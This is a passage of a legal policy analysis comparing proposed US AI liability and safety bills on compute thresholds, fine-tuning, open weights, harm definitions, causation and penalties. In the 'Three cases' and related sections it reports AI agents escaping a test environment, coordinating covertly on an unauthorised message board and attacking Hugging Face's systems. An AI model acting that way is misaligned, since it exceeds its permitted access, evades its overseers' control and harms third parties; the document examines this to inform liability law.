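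The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes further in its July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide that question under the *Restatement*. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

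All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would share the liability, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Independent deployers and users would be exempt from the act, and developers could not pass the cost on to them by contract. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. It is unclear whether this provision limits the general rule or repeats part of it. If it is a limit, a company that released its weights would have less liability than one that kept them private, which the institute is very unlikely to want.

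The model bill also allows lawsuits and civil penalties for a "violation", but its liability section does not prohibit anything. A developer could therefore be liable under that section without having broken any rule. Courts would probably still let victims sue, though they might hesitate to impose a penalty of up to $5 million per violation on such a developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for replacing reasonable care with strict liability, mainly on the grounds that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care and that victims cannot prove negligence without access to evidence held by the laboratories. The evidence problem is real, but a legislature could instead address it by making the developer prove that it was careful, as British workplace law does, or by requiring the kind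 of records that Kierans and colleagues describe. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused the catastrophe, and the laboratories may hold that evidence too.

The model bill would leave existing negligence claims in place, so reasonable care would still govern smaller harms. If a criminal used a model to do $900 million of property damage and nothing worse, the victims would have to show that the developer was careless, but they would not have to show this if the damage were $1.1 billion.

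## Which developers and which modified models would be covered

The AI LEAD Act would cover almost anyone who builds software that makes predictions. Bills aimed at catastrophic harm mostly cover a few companies, which they pick out in four ways:

- Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training the model. A company can estimate it before training starts, so it suits duties that begin then. It misses smaller models that are dangerous for their size.
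- Training cost is the market price of that computing power. A cost test keeps universities and hobbyists outside the law as chips get cheaper, but dangerous models can drop out for the same reason.
- Revenue or spending describes the company. Such a test spares firms that could not afford audits, but it misses a small firm with a dangerous model. A revenue test also misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing.
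- Demonstrated capability is what the model can do in tests. It tracks danger most closely, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and a company that would rather stay outside the law has a reason to test gently.

### The thresholds

The usual compute threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 25,000 chips would need about 116 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

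SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. At $2 per chip-hour, a $120 million run would not have been covered, because it would have used only about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. The cost test would become harder to meet than the operations test once the price fell below about $1.44 per chip-hour. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected that to happen by 2027.

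Some of the duties applied before training, so a company had to predict the size of its run. A company that planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but continued past the threshold would have lacked the safety protocol it should have had before training began. The bill set out no procedure for this case.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill by Obernolte and Trahan, also uses 10^26 operations but has no cost test for the model. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, must report safety incidents and publish a report on each model it deploys. The heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

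- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It needs a safety framework and a yearly audit.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends its spending tests in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to spare smaller companies red tape. But a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $8 billion on models for its own researchers and earned $40 million would not need a safety framework. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover that laboratory, because a company training very large models need meet only one of two financial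 tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives these as more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending.

| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | None |
| SB 53 | Compute threshold | Over $500 million annual revenue for the full duties |
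| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and spending, for the heavier duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large models | Revenue or research spending |
| AI LEAD Act | Almost any predictive software | None |
| Future of Life Institute product-liability bill | Capability | None |

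The figures for SB 53 come from a California Assembly analysis. Developers that meet only the bill's compute threshold publish a shorter transparency report. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. According to National Law Review, the duty of care in Senator Blackburn's draft falls on "AI developers", a broader class than the chatbot makers in Barnes & Thornburg's detailed account.

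### Fine-tuned models under SB 1047

Suppose company A trains a covered model and company B fine-tunes it. SB 1047 treated B's model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. B then became a developer with all the duties described earlier. Below those thresholds, the bill's supporters understood B's model to be a "covered model derivative", for which A stayed responsible.

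Derivatives also included exact copies and copies that somebody had combined with other software or modified without fine-tuning. These had no cost limit, so a deployer could spend $50 million building a product around A's model without becoming a developer.

If B spends $4 million fine-tuning A's model, B has no duties under the bill, as the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms. thezvi reads the bill as leaving A responsible. The text is less clear, because a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the cost of fine-tuning "exceeds" $10 million. On a literal reading, B's model is neither a covered model nor a derivative. Nor would a criminal's $300 version with the safeguards trained out be either one, though the bill was supposed to address that kind of modification.

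"Exceeds" looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would probably not have applied it literally, since A's tests had to account for later fine-tuning anyway. A would also have remained responsible for its original model, and could have been in breach if it carelessly let that model materially enable the harm.

If B spends $12 million, it passes the cost test but may fail the compute test. At $2 per chip-hour, the money buys about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the 3 × 10^25 the bill required, so A would stay responsible. At that spending, B would become the developer only if the rent fell to about 58 cents per chip-hour.

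| B's fine-tuning | Who owes the duty for the new version | If A had published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | A, on the likely intended reading | Still A, but it need not be able to shut down B's copy |
| $12 million, under 3 × 10^25 operations | A | Still A, with the same exception |
| $12 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | B | Still B |

Even in the last case, A would have had some responsibility, because it had to consider in its tests whether someone could use its model to create another dangerous one. thezvi also notes that a single developer's fine-tuning had to reach the threshold on its own for responsibility to shift. If B and then C each spent $8 million, A would still have been responsible for the model after $16 million of changes by others.

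The FRONTIER Act's total instead includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This stops a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training into stages. B could also count as having trained a frontier model after spending $4 million, because the total already includes A's operations. B would then have to file model and incident reports, but it would need a safety framework only if it was also a large developer.

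### Modification in the product-liability bills

Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill by Durbin and Hawley, whether a change counts as a "substantial modification" depends on what the developer authorised or could have anticipated, not on what the change cost. A $300 fine-tune that gives the model an unexpected use might count, while a $12 million fine-tune for legal work would not if the developer had invited it.

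If someone substantially modifies a model, the original developer is not strictly liable for harm that the modification "solely" caused. A victim could still claim that the developer had failed to take reasonable care in the design, for example by using safeguards that anyone could quickly remove.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A model counts as a frontier model if it can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. Models built and used for one well-defined task are exempt.

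That definition is much broader than the word "frontier" suggests. A general-purpose chatbot that could talk a vulnerable teenager into suicide would seem to qualify, even if it cost little to train. The bill also defines anyone who conducts a training run above 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, with the number in brackets for each state to fill in. But liability applies only to frontier models, so the compute test adds little.

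Courts would decide whether a model was defective under the state's existing product law, helped by a list of factors:

- whether a person could realistically have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time
- whether the developer had reasonable security, misuse safeguards and monitoring
- whether its testing before release was rigorous and independent enough.

A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly, and following the state of the art would not be a complete defence. If it failed to keep test results and logs for six years, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it.

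Under the model bill, someone other than the developer who makes a "substantial alteration" to a model becomes its manufacturer. For this to apply, the developer must prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that it was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Because it is well known in the field that people train the safeguards out of open-weight models, a company that published its weights would almost always remain the manufacturer.

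The Future of Life Institute would also make the whole "value chain" jointly and severally liable, which normally means a victim can recover the full amount from any one defendant. The chain includes everyone whose work on or use of the model contributed to the harm, except those with a very remote connection. A clinic that deployed a defective model could therefore have to pay all the damages, even though, according to the proposed findings, deployers have little ability to test or fix one. The AI LEAD Act would usually release the clinic if the developer was in court and could pay.

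The clinic would be liable only "to the extent" that its own conduct was a proximate cause. A court might read that as limiting the clinic's liability to its own share, which would undo most of the joint liability. If a court did not read it that way, the clinic could seek a contribution from the developer. The bill would also void any contract that made the clinic cover the developer's losses.

### Responsibility for open-weight models after release

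A company that publishes its model's weights can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards, but it cannot stop them or take the model back. Supporters of holding the company responsible argue that it knew this when it published, that publication was the last moment at which anyone could have prevented the misuse, and that the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or have no money. Opponents reply that the wrongdoers are the people who removed the safeguards and used the model to hurt someone. They add that if the original company had to pay for everything strangers did with its model, it would keep its weights private, and researchers and small firms would lose access.

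SB 1047 took a middle position. The developer did not have to shut down copies outside its control or report incidents involving them, but it had to take reasonable care over safeguards for them before release. For example, it could test a version without safeguards or leave dangerous biological data out of the training set. thezvi regards the limit on the shutdown requirement as a special exemption for open models, and warns that developers' inability to shut down every copy is part of what makes these models unsafe.

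The dispute is hardest to settle when fine-tuning can remove every available safeguard. The only effective precaution is then to keep the weights private, but this prevents very little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable model.

SB 1047 made that argument harder to use, because its exclusion for publicly available information did not apply to information that people could get only from another covered model. The developer would have had to argue that it did not cause the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expects judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. The company that first published a model at a new level of capability would therefore have run the greatest legal risk, and a company that published a similar one a year later would have run much less. This seems fair, since only the first release gives criminals something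 new. (Restrictions on publishing weights also raise free-speech objections.)

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to large models, and research since his veto partly supports him. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 10^19 operations at the rate assumed earlier, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

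Under SB 1047's rule on derivatives, a smaller model distilled from Google's would not have counted as a version of Google's model, because a distilled model is not a copy of its teacher. The computing operations used to train Google's model would not normally count towards the smaller model's total either.

The same researchers made their model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its score on a difficult mathematics exam from 50% to 57% without further training. None of these bills' thresholds counts the computing power used to run a model, so a user with a large budget may get much more out of a model than its training compute suggests.

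Developers have also shifted effort from pre-training to later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold. SB 1047 left this unclear, though thezvi assumed that a developer's own fine-tuning costs counted towards the $100 million.

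Open-weight models shorten the time for which a threshold is useful. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If a large closed model gains a dangerous capability, a company the law doesn't cover may soon release an open-weight model with a similar one.

None of this proves that models below 10^26 operations can cause a catastrophe. Mathematics scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a distilled model may match the original only on the tasks it was trained on. Compute is still a reasonable first filter, because new capabilities have tended to appear first in expensive models and a company can check before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, but it works badly as the only test. A law could keep the compute threshold for duties that apply before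 training, and also cover any model, whatever its size, that is later found to have a listed dangerous capability.

### Internal use

OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would have covered an unreleased model if it was large enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model it only uses itself. It must still report incidents, and a large developer must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

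Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not cover a similar attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model. Lawmakers presumably wanted to avoid penalising companies for finding dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, but they could limit the exemption to tests that stay contained.

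### Powers to update the thresholds

SB 1047 required a state agency to revise both compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much computing power had gone into models reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. A nine-member board had to approve any change. The agency could not alter the $100 million and $10 million amounts, which rose only with inflation.

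This would have made the power to lower the compute thresholds much less useful. Suppose a dangerous model costs $300 million to train, and better methods cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds each year. A competitor could match it for $100 million after one year and about $33 million after two. Even if the agency lowered the compute threshold to almost nothing, the bill would not cover the cheaper models. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature on which companies to cover, according to the California Assembly analysis.

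The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. But the bill also tells the under secretary to choose levels that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account gains in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the under secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them within the law.

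## Catastrophic harms only, or all foreseeable harms

A legislature can limit a duty of care to catastrophes, such as mass death or a billion dollars of damage, or extend it to every injury that a developer should have foreseen. SB 1047's duty covered only catastrophes, and so do the FRONTIER Act's safety requirements. The AI LEAD Act and Senator Blackburn's draft have no severity threshold.

### The definitions

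| Proposal | People | Money | How the harm must come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 ("critical harm") | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model acting autonomously; comparably severe threats |
| FRONTIER Act ("catastrophic risk") | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | One incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
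| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape their developer's control |
| AI LEAD Act ("harm") | One | Any amount | Use of an AI system |
| Blackburn draft, chatbot duty | One user | Any amount | Foreseeable harm linked to how the chatbot is designed to operate |

SB 1047 put no number on "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. Its last category of harm, for comparably severe threats, would have let a court include disasters the drafters had not thought of.

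The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no such category. Suppose an engineer relies on a model's mistaken calculation, and a dam fails and kills 200 people. The model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything like murder or theft, or evaded anyone's control, so the disaster would fall outside the definition. The "single incident" requirement excludes other large harms. If criminals used a model to defraud 2 million people of $600 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but a court would probably treat it as 2 million incidents. The Act counts damage to intangible property, which presumably includes data, but not falls in share prices.

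Both bills exclude harm from information that people can get elsewhere, though they define "elsewhere" differently. SB 1047's exclusion covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a paper in an obscure journal might not have been enough to excuse the developer. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion requires only that the information be public in a "substantially similar form", and the obscure paper would probably qualify. But the FRONTIER Act does not count another general-purpose AI model as an alternative source, even a small one, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only covered models.

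Both also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a criminal's hacking program used a model only to translate its menus into English, the developer would not be responsible for the hack.

The U.S. Senate text of the AI LEAD Act defines harm broadly, including losses that follow from someone else's injury, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship.

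The duty of care in Senator Blackburn's draft covers only harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, while the draft's right to sue has no such limit. According to MeriTalk, the duty also applies only if the harm is tied to how the system is designed to operate. Her earlier outline, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would have required companies to regularly assess how their algorithms and "engagement mechanics" contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms.

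### Three cases

The first case is hypothetical. A model gives a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon, and the weapon kills hundreds of people.

The second is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that many parallel copies of OpenAI's models, running as agents, escaped from their test environment and exploited many vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own.

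In the third case, a teenager dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reported that this had happened to at least two teenagers before Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, and that their parents had testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Act's findings mention such deaths.

| Proposal | Biological weapon | Hugging Face attack | Teenager's suicide |
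|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered, unless the help was readily available elsewhere | Damage probably too small, but the risk might have counted | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, with a similar exception | Damage too small, but the risk might count, and OpenAI would have to report the loss of control | Not covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Victims could sue | Harm covered, but Hugging Face might be unable to sue | Family could sue |
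| Blackburn draft, chatbot duty | Victims not covered, as they are not users | Not covered, as Hugging Face was not a user | Covered |
| Blackburn draft, right to sue | Victims could sue | Probably covered | Family could sue |

The entries on damage are based on what Baker Botts observed in November 2026, that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face's losses could have exceeded SB 1047's lower threshold of $500 million, but that seems unlikely for an intrusion into one company's systems.

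The attack is the hardest of the three to classify. It did too little damage to count as a catastrophe, and the victim was another company, so a duty to protect chatbot users would not cover it. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the attack better because, as MeriTalk describes it, the bill has no catastrophe threshold. Hawley's examples include an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. The CLAIM Act would also cover hacking by agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

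### The case for a narrow duty

Ordinary liability works worst for catastrophes, which can cost far more than a company owns, and insurance may not cover the difference. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI-assisted pandemics. One such event could also bankrupt the insurer. Injuries caused by chatbots are smaller and more frequent, so insurers can learn what they cost.

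This is a good reason to legislate for catastrophes first, but smaller harms may still need a statute. A small company can go bankrupt over small harms too. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) recounts that Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of the company's staff, so the technology may remain in use after the company that people were suing is gone.

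The federal government also has a clearer interest in catastrophes. A pathogen can spread across state borders, and federal agencies know more about weapons than state courts do. One of the Senate aides who described the September negotiations gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example of a risk that states should leave to Congress (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). States have much more experience with injuries to individuals, which their courts handle every day. But companies sell chatbots nationally, and Congress already regulates the safety of cars and toys, so the federal government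 still has an interest in smaller harms, though a weaker one.

A narrow duty would probably interfere less with speech. It would mainly require a developer to stop its model from helping with weapons and breaking into computers. Under a duty that also covers psychological harm, the developer has to decide what the model may say to a lonely or depressed person, and a cautious company might block conversations that would have helped. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that Blackburn's chatbot duty, which mirrors a separate bill about online platforms called the Kids Online Safety Act, is so vague and broad that it would leave developers in "a minefield" (ITIF, 2026). The words "reasonably foreseeable" are no vaguer here than in any negligence case. The breadth is a more serious problem, because people disagree much more about what counts as psychological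 harm from a conversation than about whether someone has a broken leg.

### The case for a broad duty

Courts learn more from frequent harms because they hear more cases. After 50 lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, judges would know what safeguards exist, what they cost and how often they fail. A duty that applied only after a catastrophe had occurred would not yet have produced any cases against frontier developers. Some lessons from the self-harm cases would also apply to catastrophic harms, since monitoring conversations and testing a model under pressure help prevent both suicide and terrorism. But a chatbot company could become very good at recognising suicidal teenagers without learning whether its model can help a virologist cause catastrophic harm.

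The threshold also excludes most of the people whom AI harms. If 60 users killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, their deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. Their families could still sue for negligence, but the statute would do nothing to prevent the deaths.

In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn argues that companies owe a duty of care to people who board a plane, buy a coffee pot or eat at a restaurant, and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. She overstates this, since courts have already let negligence claims against chatbot makers go ahead. Her comparison is still a useful argument against limiting the duty to catastrophic harms, because few people would accept a law that required coffee pot makers to prevent only fires that kill more than 50 people.

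#### Chatbots and minors

The most developed proposals for a broad duty concern children. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, writes that nearly 30% of American teenagers use chatbots daily and that one in five use them to seek mental health advice. She wants companies whose products minors widely use to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. She attributes the risk largely to design choices, such as giving the chatbot a human persona, simulating an emotional relationship and keeping users engaged for as long as possible. Lawsuits help clarify the law, but they come after the harm. Congress has required companies to prevent widespread, foreseeable risks before, for example in the Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act.

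Nonnecke answers two objections:

- Critics say the duty would stifle innovation. She replies that car and toy makers have had decades of safety regulation and still contribute about $1.2 trillion and $155 billion a year to the American economy. These figures show that an industry can survive safety law, but not what the law cost. She also cites the federal five-star crash ratings, which led car makers to compete on safety. The ratings inform buyers and do not set a standard of care, so they support publishing test results more than they support the duty itself.
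- Critics say the duty would hurt start-ups. She replies that reasonableness is flexible, so courts would be unlikely to expect as much from a small company as from a giant. This is doubtful. Negligence law does not usually excuse beginners, and a teenager is in as much danger from a small company's chatbot as from a large one's. A court would consider how much a precaution costs, but might well conclude that a company that cannot afford basic safeguards should not offer a companion chatbot to children.

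Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the duty to bind deployers as well as developers and to cover the design, development and operation of chatbots. Companies would have to demonstrate reasonable care by evaluating their products' safety for minors and publishing the results. The group says that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI, and that large companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, which is a strong reason to apply this duty to smaller developers too, whereas the catastrophe bills cover only the largest.

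In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks OpenAI could probably have caught this under a law with risk assessments and a duty of care. The required tests would be the main way to catch such a failure. The duty would matter afterwards, because a company that knew about the failure and released the product anyway would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

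A chatbot bill on the website of the Consumer Federation of America goes further and would require providers to check at least once a month for "emotional dependence" and "compulsive usage", using metrics that a federal commission would set. Both conditions are much harder to define than death or injury. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be dependent on it or may be writing a novel with it. Official metrics would make the obligation clearer only if the commission found ones that distinguish such cases.

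A legislature can enact both kinds of duty. Democrats put forward a liability draft and Senator Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks on the same day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Americans for Responsible Innovation supports both a chatbot duty and federal standards for frontier developers. If the laws are separate, a dispute over what a chatbot may say to a teenager need not delay rules about biological weapons.

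### What "materially enabled" means

SB 1047 did not define "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expects judges to apply but-for causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions. Under that test, a model would not have materially enabled an attack just by being useful to the attacker. For example, correcting the spelling in a terrorist's notes would help the terrorist but would not meet the test, because the attack would have happened anyway.

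Whether a model enabled an attack can depend more on the attacker than on the model. Suppose a model cuts the cost of building a weapon from $200,000 to $100,000. It would enable an attack by someone with $150,000, but not by someone with $1 million, who could have built the weapon without it. The developer does not know which kind of attacker will use the model.

Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon, and 10 of them could do it without the model.

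- With a strong model, 30 of them could do it. Of those 30, 20 needed the model, so if one of them attacks, the chance that the model was necessary is two in three. A plaintiff who has to show that it was more likely than not could succeed.
- With a weaker model, 15 could do it. Only five of the 15 needed the model, so the chance is one in three. The plaintiff would lose without further evidence about the attacker.

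The weaker model still increased the number of capable terrorists by half. On statistical evidence alone, a plaintiff would win only if the model had more than doubled that number. Chat logs might decide the case, for example by showing that the attacker had been stuck for months before the model solved the problem.

The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. This sounds less demanding, because a contribution can be substantial without being necessary. If the attacker with $1 million used the model's design for the weapon, the model surely contributed to the attack, even though he could have paid an expert for another design. The bill does not define "materially contribute" either, so a court could decide that the phrase also requires but-for causation.

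The exclusion for public information raises a similar difficulty. A model might use only textbook facts to explain the jargon to an attacker, put the steps in order and work out why his last attempt failed. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a "substantially similar form" handles this better than SB 1047's wording, because help with one person's failed experiment is not available in a textbook.

### Harm risked and harm that occurred

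A threshold can apply to the harm a developer risked or to the harm that occurred. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both apply it to the harm risked, while the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill applies it to the harm that occurred.

The harm risked is the better test for a duty of care, because the duty governs what a company does before anyone knows how things will turn out. Two companies that release equally dangerous models with equally poor safeguards are equally careless, even if one terrorist succeeds and the other fails. This test also solves much of the problem with the weaker model. A developer that can foresee five more capable terrorists can foresee an increased risk of an attack, even though no one could later prove which attack it had enabled.

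The disadvantage is that somebody has to estimate the risk. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator could argue that hundreds of agents able to coordinate a break-in at one company could have done the same to a hospital network or a bank, so the test posed a material risk of much greater harm. OpenAI could answer that the agents attacked a single company and caused no catastrophe. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since the agents had escaped and OpenAI was no longer choosing their targets, but establishing what they could have done elsewhere would take expert evidence and be much harder than establishing the damage at Hugging Face.

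A law can penalize a company for breaching its duty even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a company carelessly released a model that could help kill thousands, and a bungled attack using it killed three people. Under SB 1047, the company would have breached its duty because of the deaths it risked. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that most fines required a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but does not state that the harm had to be critical, so three deaths could have been enough for a fine. The company would have owed nothing under a statute that applied its threshold to the harm that occurred.

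## Penalties for unreasonable risk before anyone is harmed

A statute can judge a company by the harm it risked and still penalize it only after an injury occurs. Negligence law always requires an injury. The early drafts of SB 1047 included the power to penalize companies before one occurred, but the California legislature removed much of that power in August 2024, after Anthropic asked it to.

### Why negligence law waits

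In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), railway guards helped a man aboard a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railway and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." He held that the guards might have wronged the package's owner but had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about the package suggested danger to somebody standing so far away.

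The plaintiff in *Palsgraf* was injured, so her case was about whom a careless person wrongs. Lawyers have since applied its phrase "negligence in the air" more widely, to carelessness that has not injured anyone. In *Unrealized Torts* (2002), the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky defend the rule that such carelessness does not support a negligence claim, using cases such as people who have breathed in a toxic substance but are not ill. They argue that negligence law gives victims a claim against whoever injured them, and that someone who has only been exposed to a risk has not yet suffered that wrong.

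A public official is also much better placed than private plaintiffs to act on a risk spread across the whole population. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 Americans. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but spread over about 330 million people, the risk to each person is one in 330,000. No court could hear 330 million claims of that size, and whether anyone could bring even one depends on the rules of standing to sue.

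Criminal law often punishes people for creating a risk even when no one is harmed, as it does with drunk drivers who get home safely. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. This offence, reckless endangerment, requires the defendant to have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer that never considered whether its model could help a terrorist would probably not be guilty, however careless that was.

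Britain's workplace safety law goes further, since prosecutors can enforce its general duty without proving recklessness or injury. In a 1993 case the Science Museum in London had maintained its cooling towers badly, which could have let the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease escape into the street. The prosecution had not shown that any passer-by had breathed in the bacterium, but the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction because exposing the public to a possible danger was enough.

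### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, victims sue after a harm and the threat of their lawsuits makes companies careful. Under regulation, the state imposes requirements beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on four factors:

- Knowledge. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and the precautions, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. AI developers know their models best, but governments know more about biological and nuclear weapons.
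- Ability to pay. A company has little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for, which favours regulation.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. This also favours regulation, and it matters for AI because an attacker can hide which model he used.
- Administrative cost. Courts spend money only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors cost money every year, which favours liability. The advantage is small for frontier AI, because there are so few developers to inspect.

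Shavell concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is enough by itself for many risks, and that society should use both. A duty of care with penalties before harm combines the two. The company still chooses its own precautions, as it would under negligence law, but the state can judge them before a disaster happens.

### The insolvency calculation

The second factor matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm.

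- The expected harm is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year.
- The developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion a year.

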